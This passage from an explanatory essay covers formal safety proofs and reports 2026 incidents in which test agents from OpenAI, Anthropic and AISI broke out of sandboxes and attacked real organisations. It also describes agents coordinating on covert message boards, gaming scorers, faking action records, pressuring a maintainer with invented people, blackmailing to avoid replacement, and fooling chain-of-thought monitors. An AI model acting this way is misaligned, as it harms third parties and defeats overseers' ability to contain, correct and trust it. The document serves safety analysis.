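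The proof's reliability depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a storm brings 15 units a day, the level could rise by 11 a day and pass 100 on the third day, even though the proof contained no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a system that takes one step a second, with *ε* at one in a million, this guaranteed minimum is about 92% after a day but less than 8% after 30 days.

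People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring a plan to be safe in every case. This is more reliable than a single prediction, but if the list is long, almost no plan may pass. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. That is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only as billions of learned numbers inside the AI, while a safety proof needs one that people can inspect. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler, checkable version of it together. It cites methods that can measure the error between the two, but presents the combined system as a vision for future research.

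The specification can fail even when the world model is perfect. The rule in the example mentions only overflow, so the AI could empty the reservoir into the valley below and still satisfy it. A limit on the daily release would prevent that, but developers have to foresee the danger to add one. A rule against harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. Developers can use something easier to measure instead, such as how often users complain, but a capable system may then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

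Some specifications are already simple enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a provable time limit or a remote off switch. These guarantees apply to equipment around an AI, like the limiter in the heating example, and do not require a general definition of harm.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

The verifier was also a serious obstacle in 2024, because proving even simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems would take over much of this work. As of late 2026, AI writes long proofs of research-level mathematics, and a computer checks every step. The proof checker can be small and simple, so people do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

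Proofs will probably help most with ordinary software. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from an older programming language into a safer one and proving that the new version does the same thing. Developers could also seek proofs for the software that confines an AI, such as the parts that control its internet access or keep its test environment closed. Such proofs still depend on assumptions about the hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

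Making proofs easier to find also reduces the drawbacks of rejecting programs that nobody can verify. If an AI can find a proof in minutes that would have taken a specialist months, fewer harmless programs fail the test and the delays that worry Gumbau Mezquita become shorter. Rice's theorem still holds, so some safe programs will always fail, but a developer needs only enough useful ones to pass.

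The world model and the specification have not become easier to write to the same extent. A mathematical conjecture is already a precise statement, but to prove that "this model will never resist shutdown", somebody first has to define resistance in terms of what the model does and how the world responds. The proofs about corrigible agents avoid this difficulty by assuming much simpler agents than today's models.

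AI can help with specifications too, for instance by drafting several versions and finding cases where they conflict. But a proof checker cannot determine whether a specification matches what people meant. In the reservoir example, it would approve a plan that flooded the valley. People still have to read the specification and notice what is missing, which gets harder as the system's task gets broader.

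## What tests and incidents show about present systems

Nobody has proved that a frontier model will stay within its instructions, so developers test their models. In the summer of 2026, several of those tests got out of control. The investigations that followed show in unusual detail what present systems do when a task is hard and nobody is monitoring them closely.

### What OpenAI's agents were doing

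In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone on a sealed virtual computer without internet access. But the agents shared a service that supplied them with software and had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used that service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

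Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the events of 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

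The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score. Many had exercises that were probably impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any exercise, according to Greenblatt's own summary of the investigation (2026). But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get around its check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have gained them any points.

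Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to join. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the fakes the researchers noticed were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer rather than human readers.

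According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Other agents then attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem sooner, which is part of California's case against it. In late May a team inside the company saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run with the same behaviour, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new board by the next day.

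Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July started an investigation that connected the two events a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main revelations that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone.

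Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it ended the ExploitGym runs, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI was able to shut these systems down, but for eleven days after the second message board appeared, nobody knew that it needed to.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and flags signs of misbehaviour. The company ran this monitor during much of its training but not during these evaluations. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

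The company has since made changes of three kinds:

- *Isolation.* High-risk work runs on more strongly separated virtual computers, behind two independent sets of network controls, so that one compromised service should no longer open a path to the internet.
- *Monitoring.* Every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools must have a chain-of-thought monitor. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they should pause the work.
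- *Training.* Models earn rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and they practise distrusting instructions from agents with no authority over them.

In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested these measures on a smaller scale. The company describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

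Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues could answer, none of which covered how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the unmarked deletions contained nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators could not query the main model. To help read transcripts that were too long for people, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected to calling such an investigation independent. They also quoted a footnote in which the investigators describe an AI assistant's account of one deceptive act as substantially misleading because it did not make clear that the act was malicious.

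### Anthropic's seven runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude was supposed to be in a sealed simulation, but a contractor had left a connection open, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations through it.

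In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, obtaining several hundred rows of data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software that ended up on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

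In August Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, including one from a seventh run in January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each of these models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases found in a further review. Claude had submitted real forms by mistake, including a false tip about a murder, and had bypassed restrictions on US government agencies' websites, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. At least one case occurred outside tests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. An Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for work when the model queried a state agency's database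 without paying the fee. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked round obstacles instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed.

### AISI's ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the filters that block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

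In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

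### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real and had carried out the exercise as instructed. On this reading, the people who run the tests should prevent such incidents, and much of that work takes little effort. They should check that the environment is sealed, make sure that each task has a solution, and tell the model what is off limits. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model's actions can reveal that the second sentence is false.

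The design of the tests affected the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public products. Some LessWrong commenters want developers to retire ExploitGym because an agent given an impossible task can succeed only by cheating.

But Anthropic has withdrawn its first interpretation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its security and its models. In its later assessment, Anthropic identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

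Most of the evidence comes from replaying the incidents with changes. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In the original setting, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. AISI later replayed its own incident and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. In some of AISI's original runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

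Removing the conditions that allowed the attack would have prevented it, but something was also wrong with the agents that took part, because others read the message board and declined to join. Anthropic's models differ widely in how often they misbehave under the same conditions. The October cases suggest that the fault also appears outside hacking tests, and ordinary work includes impossible tasks too.

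If only the tests were at fault, developers can keep control of present models by being more careful. If the models were at fault as well, even careful containment protects people only until a model finds a gap in it, and more capable models will be better at finding gaps. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. METR has documented dozens of other cases across the major developers and wants investigators to establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

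Present systems need both remedies, but which one helps more depends on the model. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed, so clear instructions might have prevented that incident. Such instructions would have been less effective with Mythos 5.

### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations and ran eight of its models through them. The first is a hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. The second is a programming task that a model cannot finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment it works in.

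| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. But in the hacking exercise both did worse than Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model, so the improvement there mostly reflects how badly Mythos 5 did. The sandbox results look more like a trend. Anthropic warns against reading much into the models' exact order, because an AI auditor improvises each scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

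Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in the hacking exercise, it had first stated, correctly, that it was in a simulation. A model that is reckless only in simulations is harmless, but these results don't show whether either model would also persuade itself that the real internet was a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

Developers can remove a particular fault once they know about it. In earlier experiments, Claude blackmailed fictional people to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now attributes this to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival, and says its newer models no longer do it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's follow-up research has found agents that alter records, hide changes to code or coach a person to act for them.

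### How far training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so much depends on whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. Bad behaviour can certainly carry over. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer sheet. OpenAI discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded this. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack.

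To test whether training that rewards cheating leads to other misconduct, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises it knew could be cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In a simplified replay of the attack on Hugging Face, a model trained in this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models ever did. As far as Anthropic describes them, the exercises contained nothing about weapons, so the model seems to have learned something closer to doing whatever scores well.

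The evidence on good behaviour is more mixed. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with quite different, fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A developer who trains against a known test may therefore improve little except the score. Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct appears to improve its behaviour in a wider range of situations.

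Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This weakens but does not refute Christiano's argument that training can keep systems open to human correction.

Monitoring is supposed to catch problems that training misses, but AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the old transcripts, it found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

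### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails a task with probability *p* on each independent trial. Its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ and drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a system passes all *n* trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

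After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the tester needs 4.7 million. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours each. At 10 hours each, 3 million runs would take about 3,400 years of running time, though many could run at once. Even with a failure rate just below one in a million, a system that did 10 million tasks a day could fail about ten times a day.

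Anthropic's first count found 6 problem runs in 141,006, which is about 43 per million, or one in 23,500. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit is about one in 12,000. Both rates are far higher than one in a million, and even the upper limit is less reliable than it looks.

The failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 runs, but in most of them it may have had no opportunity to do harm. If only 600 had offered a real opportunity, the failure rate given an opportunity would be 1%. In AISI's test, where every agent had internet access, 8% of runs went wrong. A developer could also count too broadly. Dividing all seven of Anthropic's failed runs by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search would give about one failure in 69 million and make the same models look nearly 3,000 times as safe.

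The trials must also be independent, but four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and went wrong in the same way. OpenAI's agents were even less independent. Suppose that an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, and that 90% of agents will join an attack once a board exists. Tests of single agents would suggest a failure rate of 0.1%. But if 1,000 agents share a service, the chance that at least one of them starts a board is 63%, and on average 57% of the agents will join an attack.

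### When the test is not like the job

The 3/*n* limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose a model passes 3 million trials, all on tasks it can solve. If 1% of tasks in ordinary use are impossible, and the model breaks the rules in 5% of those, its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit the test appeared to establish. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Anthropic's testing had this sort of gap before the incidents, because it had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules.

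The calculation also fails if the model can detect a test and behaves differently when it does. If it detects 99.9% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 3 million trials provide information about how it behaves when it treats the situation as real. The limit is then 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, instead of one in a million. A tester who doesn't know how often the model detects tests can't calculate a limit.

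Tests can understate the danger if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, which is the usual concern. They may also exaggerate it, because several of Anthropic's models took more risks when they thought that nothing was real. Either way, the measured rate describes how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Developers can make tests more realistic, but AISI's and Anthropic's incidents show the risks of using the real internet to do so.

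### Safety cases

No single test can justify much confidence, so a developer has to combine tests with other reasons. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim that specifies the system, its use and the acceptable level of risk, then divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The developer also lists the argument's assumptions and, in a good safety case, the observations that would oblige them to withdraw the case.

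OpenAI could have written a safety case in early July for running ExploitGym without its usual safeguards. The main claim might have been that the test would harm nobody outside the company, because the agents could not reach the internet, each would be working alone, and staff would quickly stop any that misbehaved. The evidence would have been the network settings, the sandbox's design and the company's record of responding to alerts. A sceptical reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could have refuted all three reasons. Agents had reached the internet in May, they had already used one message board, and the staff who investigated on 27 June had let the run continue. Somebody at OpenAI knew each of these facts, but no procedure required anyone to check the decision to resume testing against them.

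Anthropic's risk reports come close to being safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) addresses one danger at a time. For sabotage by Anthropic's own models, it describes how the harm might happen and then argues for a series of claims. The first is that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect a dangerously misaligned model. The second is based on the results of alignment tests.

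A safety case can rest on a system's lack of capability, propensity or opportunity, the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for a loss of control. Arguments from a lack of capability get weaker with each generation of models. In a risk report, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to then, but also much better than its predecessors at getting round restrictions. As capability grows, safety cases have to rely more on a lack of propensity or opportunity, and the incidents of 2026 give reviewers many grounds to challenge those arguments.

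A good record with earlier models can be a poor guide to the next one. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the share of runs with harmful actions rose from 22% with Opus 4.7 to 82% with Mythos 5, and Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Any claim about what a model believed or intended is also open to doubt. Anthropic concedes that its July claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong, because they relied on what Claude said it believed.

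A reviewer should look hardest at where the case multiplies small probabilities. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000 and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, one task in 100,000 ends in harm. But if the reasoning that leads the model to attempt harm also leads the monitor to miss it, as it would have with Mythos 5, the monitor might miss half the attempts, and one task in 2,000 would end in harm. Two network barriers that contain the same faulty software can also fail together.

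Outside review helps only if the reviewers see enough of the evidence. For a pilot version of its risk report, Anthropic gave METR and an internal team of sceptics evidence that it did not publish. Both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and the evidence. Those doubts matter because a correct conclusion drawn from a weak argument may not hold for the next model. Later in 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Unless each term is tied to a failure rate, reviewers cannot work out how many trials without a failure would be enough to support it.
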